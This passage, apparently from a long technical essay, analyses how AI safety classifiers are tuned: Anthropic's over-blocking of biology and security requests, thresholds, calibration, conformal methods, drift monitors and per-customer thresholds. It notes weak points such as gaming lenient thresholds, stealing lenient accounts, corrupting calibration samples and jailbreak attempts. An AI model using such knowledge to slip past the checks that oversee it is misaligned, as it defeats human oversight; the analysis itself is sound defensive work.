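An activity belongs in the prohibited category if it helps attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the listed techniques, such as ways of evading detection, so a few legitimate requests will always fall into this category. For high-risk dual use, whether a request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and with what authorisation, which the text alone may not show.

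With such a list, an outsider can tell disagreements about policy from mistakes. When a penetration tester's request is rerouted to Opus, the classifier is following the policy. Much of the rerouting that Lee described was a mistake even by Anthropic's standards, because incident response is on the benign list. Malware analysis, one of the tasks that the models in Campbell and colleagues' study refused most often, closely matches another entry on that list.

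The rule on finding vulnerabilities is the hardest part of the scheme to apply. "Search this code for security holes" could belong to either dual-use category, depending on whether other models could find the holes. The classifier can't tell this from the wording of the request, and often nobody knows until someone has found the holes. The answer also changes over time. Anthropic's proposal for grading jailbreaks gives the example of Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used logging software. A model that revealed the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have helped attackers a great deal. Today every scanner detects it, so a model that revealed it would give them no advantage. If a constitution defines risk relative to other models, developers have to update it as those models improve. Otherwise, a block that was correct in July can be a false positive by autumn, even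 if the classifier and the request haven't changed.

### The August rewrite

Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe benign uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

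Users with everyday health and educational questions gained most, along with healthcare professionals doing clinical work. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* (2026) reports that the over-blocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task. The classifier still blocked questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Opus 5 now answered instead of Fable 5. Fable 5 was therefore still unusable for professional biology research or drug development, and Anthropic planned to serve those researchers through separate, verified access.

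The 85% figure is imprecise because Anthropic has used it for two different quantities. In August, Anthropic presented it as a fall in biology-related fallbacks. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same safeguards as firing 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure counts professional research requests that the classifier still blocks, but the September figure does not. If those requests made up a substantial part of all biology fallbacks, the two figures could hardly both be 85%.

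More importantly, we can't tell from either version whether the classifier still catches as much misuse as before, because real misuse is too small a share of the flags to noticeably change the total. If 100 of every 100,000 earlier fallbacks were real misuse, the new classifier could miss half of those 100 and the reduction would still round to 85%.

To measure the change in recall, a company would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same set of harmful requests, including some disguised as ordinary research, and compare the share each one caught. Anthropic checked this in some form. It wrote in its August post that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no figure, and "generally" could mean anything from a negligible loss to a serious one.

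Recall on openly professional work probably changed little, because the rules there stayed much the same. Recall is more likely to have fallen close to the new boundary, for example when someone presents part of a dangerous project as a medical or educational question. Recall may instead have improved, as it seems to have for Sharma and colleagues' later classifier, since more detailed examples may help a classifier recognise both kinds of request.

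### Later versions

Fable 5.1, released in September, brought a similar reduction for cybersecurity. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Those presumably included the July classifier, so some of the improvement may have just reversed the increase in false alarms that came with it.

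Part of the reduction also came from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 was allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, though still not to develop exploits, run penetration tests or scan compiled programs for flaws. This removed the awkward distinction between vulnerabilities that other models could find and those they couldn't. But *Made with Fable 5.1* also describes the 60% as a reduction in false positives. Blocking a search for hard-to-find vulnerabilities was correct under the July rules but became a false positive once the company permitted such searches, so removing the block looks like better accuracy.

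The Fable 5.1 system card reports that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the new model because of its greater cyber abilities, yet false positives were lower than at Fable 5's launch. Both were possible because the policy boundary had moved towards the harmful end of the imaginary line of requests, so the classifier could start blocking further from that boundary and still allow more than before. The safeguards remained more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

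Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. In early testing on three of the company's products, it produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If all the blocks were in those two subjects, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity, since reductions of 60% and 40% average 55% only with that mix.

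Two successive cuts of 60% leave 16% of the original cybersecurity blocks, and cuts of 85% and then 40% leave 9% of the biology blocks. These figures are rough because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products and in different ways. The company says the Fable 5.2 safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. In November, five months after the launch, Anthropic still blocked penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research.

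Benchmark scores can also help estimate how much the remaining blocks hinder users, because Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a related test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. That gap could easily be due to chance, since in September Anthropic had put the standard error on that test at around four points. Because the two tests differ, the scores don't show that the safeguards hindered users less in the later version. They do suggest that the safeguards hinder the average user of such tools fairly little, but a professional protein designer still can't use Fable for the central part of the job.

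### The argument for a wide margin

Anthropic's case for launching with such broad rules has three premises: misuse could be catastrophic, nobody could yet draw a precise boundary between safe and dangerous requests, and users would benefit from getting the model earlier. If all three hold, it makes sense to block widely at first and narrow the rules later. The premises are not equally convincing, and they justify more blocking in some areas than in others.

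Catastrophic harm is most plausible in biology. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. Later evidence is more mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results of an exercise in which participants used Mythos 5.2 to work on scenarios involving either rare earths or bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for results produced with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged what was new or important.

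Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed but complained that the company hadn't said clearly what result would have changed its decision. The same objection applies to the margin. If nobody has said which test result would call for stricter blocking, it is also unclear which result would justify relaxing it.

How much harm a block prevents also depends on which model answers instead. Fable's classifiers send most flagged requests to an Opus model, so a block withholds only the difference between the two models' answers. Their answers to "What is protein?" hardly differ, so blocking that question protects nobody, though it also does the user little harm unless the switch interrupts a longer task. In advanced virology the answers may differ greatly, in which case blocking prevents more harm but also hinders honest researchers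 more. The threat of catastrophe is therefore a good reason to block advanced work, as Anthropic still does, but not elementary biology.

Some of the classifier's uncertainty about what to block comes from dual-use requests, and training can't remove it. But the classifier may also have failed to learn a distinction that any biology teacher could make. Several weeks of rewriting and retraining apparently removed most of the biology fallbacks without any new way to establish who was asking, so much of the uncertainty at the launch must have been avoidable.

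Anthropic's defence is that a classifier has to withstand deliberate attempts to get past it as well as sort ordinary questions correctly. A broad rule is probably easier to defend, because it leaves fewer permitted topics that a dangerous request could imitate. The cybersecurity classifiers used at launch held up well in tests. An external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, in over 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Without a comparable test of a narrower classifier, we don't know how much of their strength came from blocking broadly.

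**The value of an earlier release.** According to Anthropic, waiting for better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz defends the decision not to wait because users would otherwise have had Opus for every request, not an unrestricted Mythos. With the release, they had Opus for something like 5% of requests. Mowshowitz still thought Anthropic should reduce that share to 1% and then to 0.1%.

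This argument seems right within its limits. Programmers who never mention biology got a better model several weeks early, while biologists gained very little but could keep using Opus. Releasing early may also have sped up the fixes, since Anthropic keeps Fable's traffic for 30 days partly to find and reduce false positives. But the argument assumes that the safeguards work and that the broad rules are temporary. The rules lasted about two months for everyday biology, and professional biologists were still waiting in November.

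Delay also harms security. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders called on the US government in June to lift the export controls, arguing that the ban disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its model GLM-5.2. They objected to the loss of the whole model, but a milder version of the argument applies to a defender whose requests keep going to Opus. If attackers can get equivalent help from another model, blocking the request does little to stop them and still slows the defender down. The argument is much weaker for abilities that no rival model has. A margin based on this reasoning should shrink as competitors catch up and grow when a new model pulls ahead, so users can expect some false alarms to return with each big advance in capability.

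## Setting a threshold and keeping it calibrated

After a company trains a classifier on its policy, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the platform acts. A classifier can be good or bad in three separate ways. Its scores may rank requests well, so that misuse usually scores higher than benign use. Its scores may be accurate probabilities, so that 30% of the requests that score 0.3 are misuse. Or its threshold may produce the false-positive rate the company intended. Developers often report the first two, but users notice only the false-positive rate.

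### Ranking, probability and the false-positive rate

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random misuse request scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. No threshold enters into it, which means a classifier's AUROC can improve while its false alarms get worse. Suppose a company compares two versions of a classifier on five benign requests and two cases of misuse, with the threshold at 0.7:

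| | Benign scores | Misuse scores | Pairs in the right order | Benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.9 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| New version | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.75, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.95 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 5 |

The AUROC rises from 0.9 to 1, but the false-positive rate also rises, from zero to 40%. In this example, that is easy to fix by setting the threshold at 0.85, where the new version catches both cases of misuse and raises no false alarms. But a company that retrained its classifier and kept the old threshold would needlessly annoy many customers.

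Moving the threshold doesn't always help, even when a classifier has a high AUROC. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a platform only uses thresholds so high that perhaps one benign request in 1,000 exceeds them. Zenity Labs' *Moving The Decision Boundary of LLM Safety Classifiers* describes how the company retrained a detector for prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) on attacks the detector used to miss. Detection on one large collection of attacks rose from about 30% to 99.2%, and the new version had the highest AUROC in a comparison across other datasets. But it also gave extremely high scores to some benign inputs, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a rival detector with a lower AUROC did better.

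*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports more extreme cases among detectors that read a model's internal activity. On Llama 3, one detector had an AUROC of 0.918 for a certain family of published jailbreaks, yet it caught only 0.2% of them at a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts. On Llama 2, the same detector caught 11% of that family at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%. Nearly all the attacks scored in a narrow band just below the threshold, so a slight change in the threshold determined whether the detector caught few of them or all of them.

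To check whether scores are true probabilities, researchers usually sort requests into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the actual share of misuse. The average gap across bins is called the expected calibration error. A classifier that ranks requests well can still have a high error. *Safety Reconstructed* found that Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers it tested but was wrong with over 90% confidence much more often than the best-calibrated one.

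Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by the same number, removes much of the calibration error. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tried this on four general models acting as moderators and reduced the error by a factor of 3.5 to 6. The best-fitting divisors were between about 6 and 8, so the original scores were far too close to 0 and 1. But temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so a company that flags the top 0.1% will still flag the same requests.

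The calibration error is also a poor guide when misuse is rare, because benign requests dominate the average. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports an error of 0.062 for a prompt-injection detector on a mixed test set, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. On the imaginary platform, a classifier that assigned every request a score of zero would have a calibration error of 0.00001, even though it would never catch any misuse.

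### What the costs imply

With true probabilities, a platform can derive its threshold from what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is misuse, $C_\text{false}$ the cost of blocking a benign request and $C_\text{miss}$ the cost of letting misuse through. Blocking has an average cost of $(1-p)\,C_\text{false}$, and allowing the request has an average cost of $p\,C_\text{miss}$. Blocking is therefore cheaper when $p\,C_\text{miss} > (1-p)\,C_\text{false}$, which rearranges to

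$$p > \frac{C_\text{false}}{C_\text{false} + C_\text{miss}}.$$

This is a standard result in cost-sensitive learning, and *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives its general form. If a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cutoff is a 1 in 10,001 probability of misuse, or about 0.01%. The platform should then block a request even when it is 99.98% sure the request is innocent, and nearly all of its flags will be false by design.

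We can also use the rule in reverse, to work out how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify a given threshold. In the earlier toy model with two bell curves, a false-positive rate of 0.1% is the best choice if a miss is about 1,900 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the platform should accept a false-positive rate of about 0.33%, or 33,000 false alarms a day, to catch 95 of the 100 cases instead of 90. A platform that required half its flags to be correct would be treating a miss as only about six times as bad as interrupting one customer. Low precision alone therefore doesn't show that a threshold is badly set.

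The hard part is estimating $C_\text{miss}$ and $C_\text{false}$. $C_\text{miss}$ should include only the harm that blocking a request prevents. That harm varies between requests, so a platform with a single cutoff is using an average that may not fit any actual case. $C_\text{false}$ depends on how the platform responds to a flag. A milder response lowers it, so under the rule the platform should flag more requests.

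### Correcting for the base rate

The cost rule needs the probability of misuse in live traffic. A classifier trained on data that is half misuse gives something else, because its scores reflect a world in which every second request is misuse. To correct them, we convert the score $s$ to odds and multiply by the ratio between the odds of misuse in live traffic and those in training:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{b/(1-b)}{b_\text{train}/(1-b_\text{train})},$$

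where $b$ is the live base rate and $b_\text{train}$ the share of misuse in the training data. On balanced data, the training odds are 1. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, and at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 these become 99 to 99,999. The probability of misuse is therefore about 0.1%.

Even so, a platform that considers a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false positive should block this request, because 0.1% is ten times its cutoff. It should block anything that scores above about 0.91. If it considered a miss only 100 times as bad, it should block only requests that score above 0.999.

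The correction is valid only if the proportion of misuse is the sole difference between the training data and live traffic. This is a strong assumption, because both benign requests and misuse in live traffic have to resemble their training examples. The result also depends on the estimated base rate. If misuse is ten times rarer than the company thinks, a score of 0.99 means a 0.01% chance of misuse instead of 0.1%, which could change the decision.

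Many companies avoid these guesses by fixing the false-positive rate and accepting whatever recall results. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example with two overlapping bell curves. A threshold of 1.65 flags 5% of benign cases however common misuse is, but the threshold that minimises total errors depends on how common misuse is. When misuse is twice as common as benign use, that threshold drops to 0.65 and flags 26% of benign cases. Misuse is so rare on the imaginary platform that treating all errors as equal would raise the threshold to about 6.8, which would catch roughly one case of misuse in a million.

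### Setting the threshold from benign scores

A company can aim for a false-positive rate of 0.1% by scoring a sample of benign requests and setting the threshold so that 0.1% of them score above it. This method needs no examples of misuse. It also needs few labels, because a random sample of live traffic is almost entirely benign.

Misuse wrongly labelled as benign in a sample pushes the threshold too high. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) offers a correction, but it would make almost no difference for random traffic on the imaginary platform. Wrongly labelling benign requests as misuse could matter more. Suppose reviewers clean a sample of 10,000 requests and wrongly discard five of the ten highest-scoring ones as misuse. The threshold then falls until ten of the remaining requests lie above it, and the true false-positive rate is about 0.15%.

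The precision of the threshold depends on the few requests above it, however large the whole sample is. With 10,000 benign requests, a 0.1% target rests on ten of them. The table gives the approximate 95% range for the true rate when 0.1% of the sample lies above the threshold:

| Benign requests in the sample | Requests above the threshold | Plausible range of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
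| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.094% to 0.106% |

In the second row, the imaginary platform could have between 5,000 and 18,000 false alarms a day. These ranges also assume that the requests are independent. If one programmer sent all ten high-scoring requests in an afternoon, the sample contains little more information than a single request would.

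A company that just wants to be right on average can live with this. If it has promised customers no more than 0.1%, it needs to leave some room. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and found that the plain method kept the true rate below its target only about half the time. Their solution is to allow fewer benign scores above the threshold. With $n$ benign scores, a target of $\alpha$ and a tolerated risk $\delta$ of exceeding it, the number allowed above is the largest $m$ for which

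$$\sum_{j=0}^{m} \binom{n}{j}\,\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-j} \le \delta.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing so few scores above the threshold if the true rate were exactly $\alpha$. For 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 allows four scores above the threshold instead of ten. The typical false-positive rate is then about 0.05%, and in the toy model recall falls from 90% to 86%. With 100,000 requests, about 83 may lie above the threshold instead of 100, so most of the lost recall returns. With fewer than 2,995 benign requests, even a threshold at the highest score in the sample can't give that confidence.

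### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a related method that has become popular for language models. For a new request $x$ with score $s(x)$, it calculates

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the scores of benign calibration requests. The platform flags the request if $p(x) \le \alpha$. Despite the name "p-value", $p(x)$ is not the probability of misuse. It describes how unusual the score would be for a benign request. With 10,000 calibration requests and a target of 0.1%, the platform flags a request when at most nine of them score as high, which is practically the quantile rule again.

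The method adds a proof that a benign request has at most a 0.1% chance of being flagged, however the scores are distributed. The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the sequence is equally probable wherever the new benign request falls among the calibration requests. Random draws from the same traffic satisfy this, but last month's calibration sample and today's traffic may not.

The guarantee is also limited because the 0.1% is an average over all the calibration samples the company might have drawn. A threshold set from any one sample will have a true rate above 0.1% a little under half the time. A company that wants confidence in its own threshold still needs the stricter rule from Tong and colleagues.

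*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal thresholds for filtering phishing and spam from about 40,000 public emails. The calibration set was 2,000 legitimate emails, and the target false-positive rate was 1%. BERT, a small language model, was trained for the task, while the two larger models were only asked to estimate the probability of phishing. The ordinary thresholds came from a separate validation sample.

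| Model | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: false positives, recall | Conformal threshold: false positives, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8%, 99.6% | 0.6%, 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0%, 93.8% | 0.8%, 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5%, 88.7% | 0.1%, 56.4% |

The conformal thresholds all met the target, though doing so had a severe drawback for GPT-4o. Chance can't explain why Claude's ordinary threshold overshot the target fourfold, because the validation sample held 1,705 legitimate emails. The overshoot probably came from how the ordinary method handled ties. Claude gave only 11 different scores, so many emails had the same score and the threshold could move only in large jumps. An ordinary quantile that handled ties cautiously might have done as well as the conformal method.

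More finely graded scores improved results in a way that changing the threshold could not. When Bista and colleagues averaged three somewhat random GPT-4o runs for each email, the number of distinct scores rose to 105, and recall reached 73% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. A model that answers only yes or no is even harder to adjust. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested such a judge with four differently worded prompts. Detection of hidden instructions ranged from 11% with 1.4% false positives to 93% with 18.9%, and there was no setting for choosing a point in between.

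### When traffic changes

A threshold is reliable only if the calibration sample resembles current traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming to flag 5% of benign prompts. On real users' prompts, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it was applied to. The small calibration sample could explain a rate of up to about 9% by chance, but not rates this high. Recalibrating on real prompts brought the rate back to between 3% and 5%. It also reduced the average detection rate on Llama 2 from 96.5% to 57%, so much of the detector's apparent recall had depended on a high false positive rate that the Dolly prompts didn't reveal.

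These were research detectors on small, older models, with a target of 5% rather than 0.1%, so the errors of commercial classifiers may differ in size or direction. Cunningham and colleagues' WildChat thresholds, for example, flagged less production traffic than intended. But both results show that a threshold set on prompts from one source can be off by a factor of two or more on prompts from another.

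When traffic changes, the conformal guarantee still limits the false-positive rate to $\alpha + \varepsilon$, provided the old and new distributions of benign requests differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in the probability they give to any event. This is almost no protection for a strict target. With a target of 0.1%, a difference of one percentage point would permit a rate of 1.1%, eleven times the target. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on one source of legitimate email and tested it on another, the false-positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1%.

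Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether a monitor could detect such changes without labels. The monitor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard method, to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference sample. For each possible score, the test computes the share of each sample below that score. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two shares is unusually big. Leong ran 800 trials with four classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrased prompts, mixed languages and public jailbreaks. Each trial began with 500 benign prompts and then switched to 300 from the changed set.

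The monitor raised an alarm in every trial. In 86.8% of trials, it did so after the switch and stayed quiet on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The rate of false alarms about drift was between 2% and 9.5%, depending on the classifier. However, the changed prompts were mostly harmful, so the typical stream went abruptly from harmless to harmful, which a real platform will never see. When only part of the stream changed, about 20% of prompts had to come from the changed set for the same test to detect the change 80% of the time. Another method, which accumulates small deviations, needed 4% in a simulation, but that is 4,000 times the imaginary platform's rate of misuse.

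Such a monitor is therefore more useful for detecting changes in benign traffic, and even there it may measure the wrong part of the distribution. In one of Leong's set-ups, the alarm required a gap of 29 percentage points. If the false-positive rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, the gap at the threshold would be 0.1 points, far too small to trigger the alarm. But the platform's flags would rise from 10,000 to 20,000 a day, which a simple count would show. The plain flag rate is probably the better monitor for false alarms on a large platform.

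The monitor also needs to be calibrated on representative prompts. Leong calibrated it on one collection of safe prompts, then gave it a mixture of general questions, code, creative writing and longer conversations. False alarms about drift rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and recalibrating on the mixture reduced them to 2.6%. Creative writing was the main cause of the increase. The classifier had rated 62% of the creative prompts unsafe, and Leong removed those from the experiment.

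After an alarm, Leong's system gave more weight to old calibration examples that resembled the new traffic, in order to repair the conformal method. To find them, it trained a simple model to tell old prompts from new ones by their internal representations. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated the two groups perfectly, so no old example counted as similar, all received the same minimum weight, and the adjustment did almost nothing. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions helped. For Llama Guard on public jailbreaks, the method's set of possible labels then contained the correct one in 88.5% of cases, up from 55.5%, with a target of 90%.

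That is an improvement, but it is of limited use here. The calibration examples were all benign and the new ones all harmful, so the experiment didn't measure false positives on benign traffic that had changed. After reweighting, the 300 calibration examples for Llama Guard also carried only about as much information as 20 equally weighted ones, and setting a threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate takes thousands. A platform with 10 million requests a day can avoid this problem by drawing a new sample, which takes minutes.

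However, drawing new samples automatically can lower recall. Suppose a large new customer does security work, and its benign requests double the platform's flags. If the system resets the threshold every night to flag 0.1% of traffic, the threshold will rise for everyone. If it rises enough to halve the other customers' false alarms, recall on their traffic would fall from 90% to 86% in the toy model, even though that traffic had not changed. Adversaries could also corrupt the calibration sample on purpose. It seems wiser to have a person review the new flags before accepting a new threshold.

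### Rescaling scores within clusters

The new customer is a problem because one threshold has to serve very different kinds of requests, and its false positive rate can vary widely between them. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns only from safe material. It sorts inputs into 50 to 200 clusters by the model's internal activations and scores each input by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster. On Llama 3, a single threshold flagged 5% of safe inputs overall. Of the 98 clusters with enough data, 71 had no safe inputs flagged and seven had more than half flagged.

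Chen and colleagues corrected this by adjusting the score $s$ separately for each cluster $c$, replacing it with $a_c s + b_c$. Separate adjustments can move a whole cluster up or down relative to the others, whereas using the same adjustment for every cluster would leave the order of the inputs unchanged. They estimated $a_c$ and $b_c$ from a small labelled sample containing 1% of the unsafe inputs and 1% of the inputs from two unfamiliar benign domains, together with half of the ordinary safe inputs. A cluster with few labelled examples stays close to an adjustment estimated from all the data, and a cluster with none uses that adjustment exactly.

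The correction reduced the share of unfamiliar benign inputs that the detector flagged from 12–92%, depending on the model, to at most 4.1%. Recall rose from 0–30% to 68–98%, with the threshold still set to flag 5% of ordinary safe inputs. Few methods reduce both kinds of error this much, but the detector performed very poorly before the correction. An ordinary classifier trained on unsafe examples reached 80–95% recall on the same test and flagged 2–7% of the unfamiliar benign inputs. The labelled sample also included hundreds of examples from the unfamiliar domains, so these domains were no longer entirely new to the detector.

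The correction worked so well because unsafe inputs and unfamiliar benign inputs were mostly in different clusters. Two to nine clusters held half of the unsafe inputs, one to three held half of the unfamiliar benign inputs, and the two sets of clusters never overlapped. The method could therefore lower the scores of the benign clusters without missing much misuse. Dual-use requests are harder to separate, because the shop administrator and the thief who ask about the same code will be in the same cluster with the same score, and no adjustment can tell them apart. Clusters should therefore help most with harmless topics that look strange to the classifier. It is unknown whether they help at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and many clusters would have too few examples to tell.

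### Different thresholds for topics and customers

A company could also choose the groups itself and give each topic or customer its own threshold. In the earlier example, security workers send 1% of requests and have a false-positive rate of 5%, against 0.05% for everyone else. Separate thresholds could give both groups a rate of 0.1%. Security workers' false alarms would then fall from 5,000 a day to 100, while everyone else's would rise from 4,950 to 9,900, so the total would stay about the same.

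The effect on recall depends on how much of the misuse looks like security work. Suppose scores follow bell curves, as in the toy model, misuse scores are distributed the same way in both groups, and recall at the shared threshold is 90%. After the change, the platform catches 93% of misuse outside security but only 43% within it. If one of the 100 daily misuse cases looks like security work, the platform catches about 93 in total, up from 90, but if half of them do, it catches only 68.

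The cost rule leads to the same conclusion. If half of all misuse is in security, a security request at the shared threshold has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of being misuse, compared with 1 in 2,000 for other requests, so there is little reason to treat the groups differently. If only 1 in 100 misuse cases is in security, the chance for a security request at the threshold is about 1 in 60,000, and blocking it is mostly a waste. To know whether separate treatment is worthwhile, a company would have to know how misuse divides between topics, which is even harder to estimate than the overall base rate.

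Efficiency and fairness can therefore conflict. When half the misuse is in security, the shared threshold is close to the most efficient option overall, yet an honest security worker is flagged 100 times as often as other people because of misuse by others in the field. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) treats this as a problem with two constraints, which limit one kind of error and how much error rates may differ between groups. Someone still has to decide which groups to compare. According to *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), a conformal guarantee that holds on average can hide large differences between easy and hard prompts, and an exact guarantee for every individual prompt is impossible without strong assumptions. A company can promise a chemist the same false-positive rate as other customers, or the same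 rate as other chemists, but it can't promise a rate for each question without such assumptions.

Thresholds for individual customers would suit businesses with unusual but steady traffic, such as a hospital or a maker of antivirus software. Setting each threshold the simplest way, to flag 0.1% of that customer's own requests, would be a serious mistake because it assumes that the customer's traffic is almost all benign. That is true of the platform as a whole but not of every account. If an account sent nothing but misuse, the platform would flag one request in 1,000 and let the rest through.

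A small customer who sends 100 requests a day needs a month to supply the 2,995 examples that the rule from Tong and colleagues requires, and their work may have changed by then. The company could keep thresholds for small accounts near the general one and let those for larger accounts move away from it as evidence accumulates, much as Chen and colleagues do with clusters. But large customers would then get fewer false alarms than independent researchers doing identical work.

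A lenient threshold also gives people a reason to look as if they qualify for it. If misuse moves into a topic with a lenient threshold, the lower recall there applies to a larger share of all misuse, so an estimate of overall recall based on last month's traffic will be too high. Accounts with lenient thresholds become more valuable to steal. Users can't see the boundaries of clusters that the system finds automatically, which makes those clusters harder to exploit but also means users can't tell why one request went through and a nearly identical one didn't. Leniency is easiest to defend when it depends on something other than the scores, such as a verified employer or a contract describing the work, because a customer can't acquire these just by sending a different mix of requests.

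## Combining evidence within a single exchange

No threshold can fully separate misuse from benign requests when their scores overlap, so the classifier needs better evidence. A single exchange often contains more evidence than a simple classifier uses. A system can read the answer along with the request, average scores over many tokens rather than relying on one, and run a second classifier when the first result is uncertain. Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic described in January 2026, does all three.

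Anthropic added most of these steps to catch more attacks or to save compute, but they can also reduce false alarms. The researchers mostly compared designs at the same refusal rate on WildChat. If a design catches more misuse at the same rate, a company can raise its threshold, giving up some of the extra detections in exchange for fewer false alarms.

### Reading the answer together with the question

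The output classifier in Anthropic's 2025 system had no access to the request, which can make an answer look more or less harmful. For example, a paragraph on the concentrations at which chlorine gas injures the lungs might look alarming alone but is ordinary advice if the user asked how to ventilate a swimming pool's plant room.

Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier to replace the input and output classifiers. It scores the request first, then scores the exchange again as each batch of new tokens arrives. It needed no special training, because an input classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 worked well when it also received the answer. In production, the exchange classifier refused about half as much traffic as a rebuilt version of the old pair, but it used 50% more compute because a larger model now processed every answer.

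It isn't clear how much of the drop came from the added context. Two classifiers that can each block an answer produce two sets of false alarms, so switching to one classifier may have helped by itself. The two systems also guarded different models, whose users may ask different things.

### Averaging over neighbouring tokens

A probe is a very cheap classifier that reads the served model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes for each token anyway. At token $t$, the probe multiplies the activations $\psi_t$ by learned weights $W$ and adds a constant $b$:

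$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}.$$

The result $z_t$ is called a logit. A logit of zero corresponds to a 50% probability $p_t$ that the exchange is harmful, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

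To keep one mistaken spike from cutting off a long answer, the researchers averaged the logits over the latest $M$ tokens during training:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

They used $M = 16$, but a window of four is easier to work by hand. Suppose the platform blocks an answer when the score rises above zero:

| Token | Harmless answer: logit | Harmless answer: average | Harmful answer: logit | Harmful answer: average |
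|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | – | −3 | – |
| 2 | −3 | – | −3 | – |
| 3 | −3 | – | −3 | – |
| 4 | 5 | −1 | 2 | −1.75 |
| 5 | −3 | −1 | 3 | −0.25 |
| 6 | −3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | −3 | −1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 8 | −3 | −3 | 2 | 2.5 |

The spike at token 4 would block the harmless answer without averaging, but the averaged score never rises above −1. The harmful answer has no logit as high as that spike, but its logits stay positive, so its average passes zero at token 6. Averaging delays this flag by two tokens, since the raw logits would have triggered it at token 4. With a window of 16 and the same background of −3, a single spike would have to exceed 45 to cause a flag.

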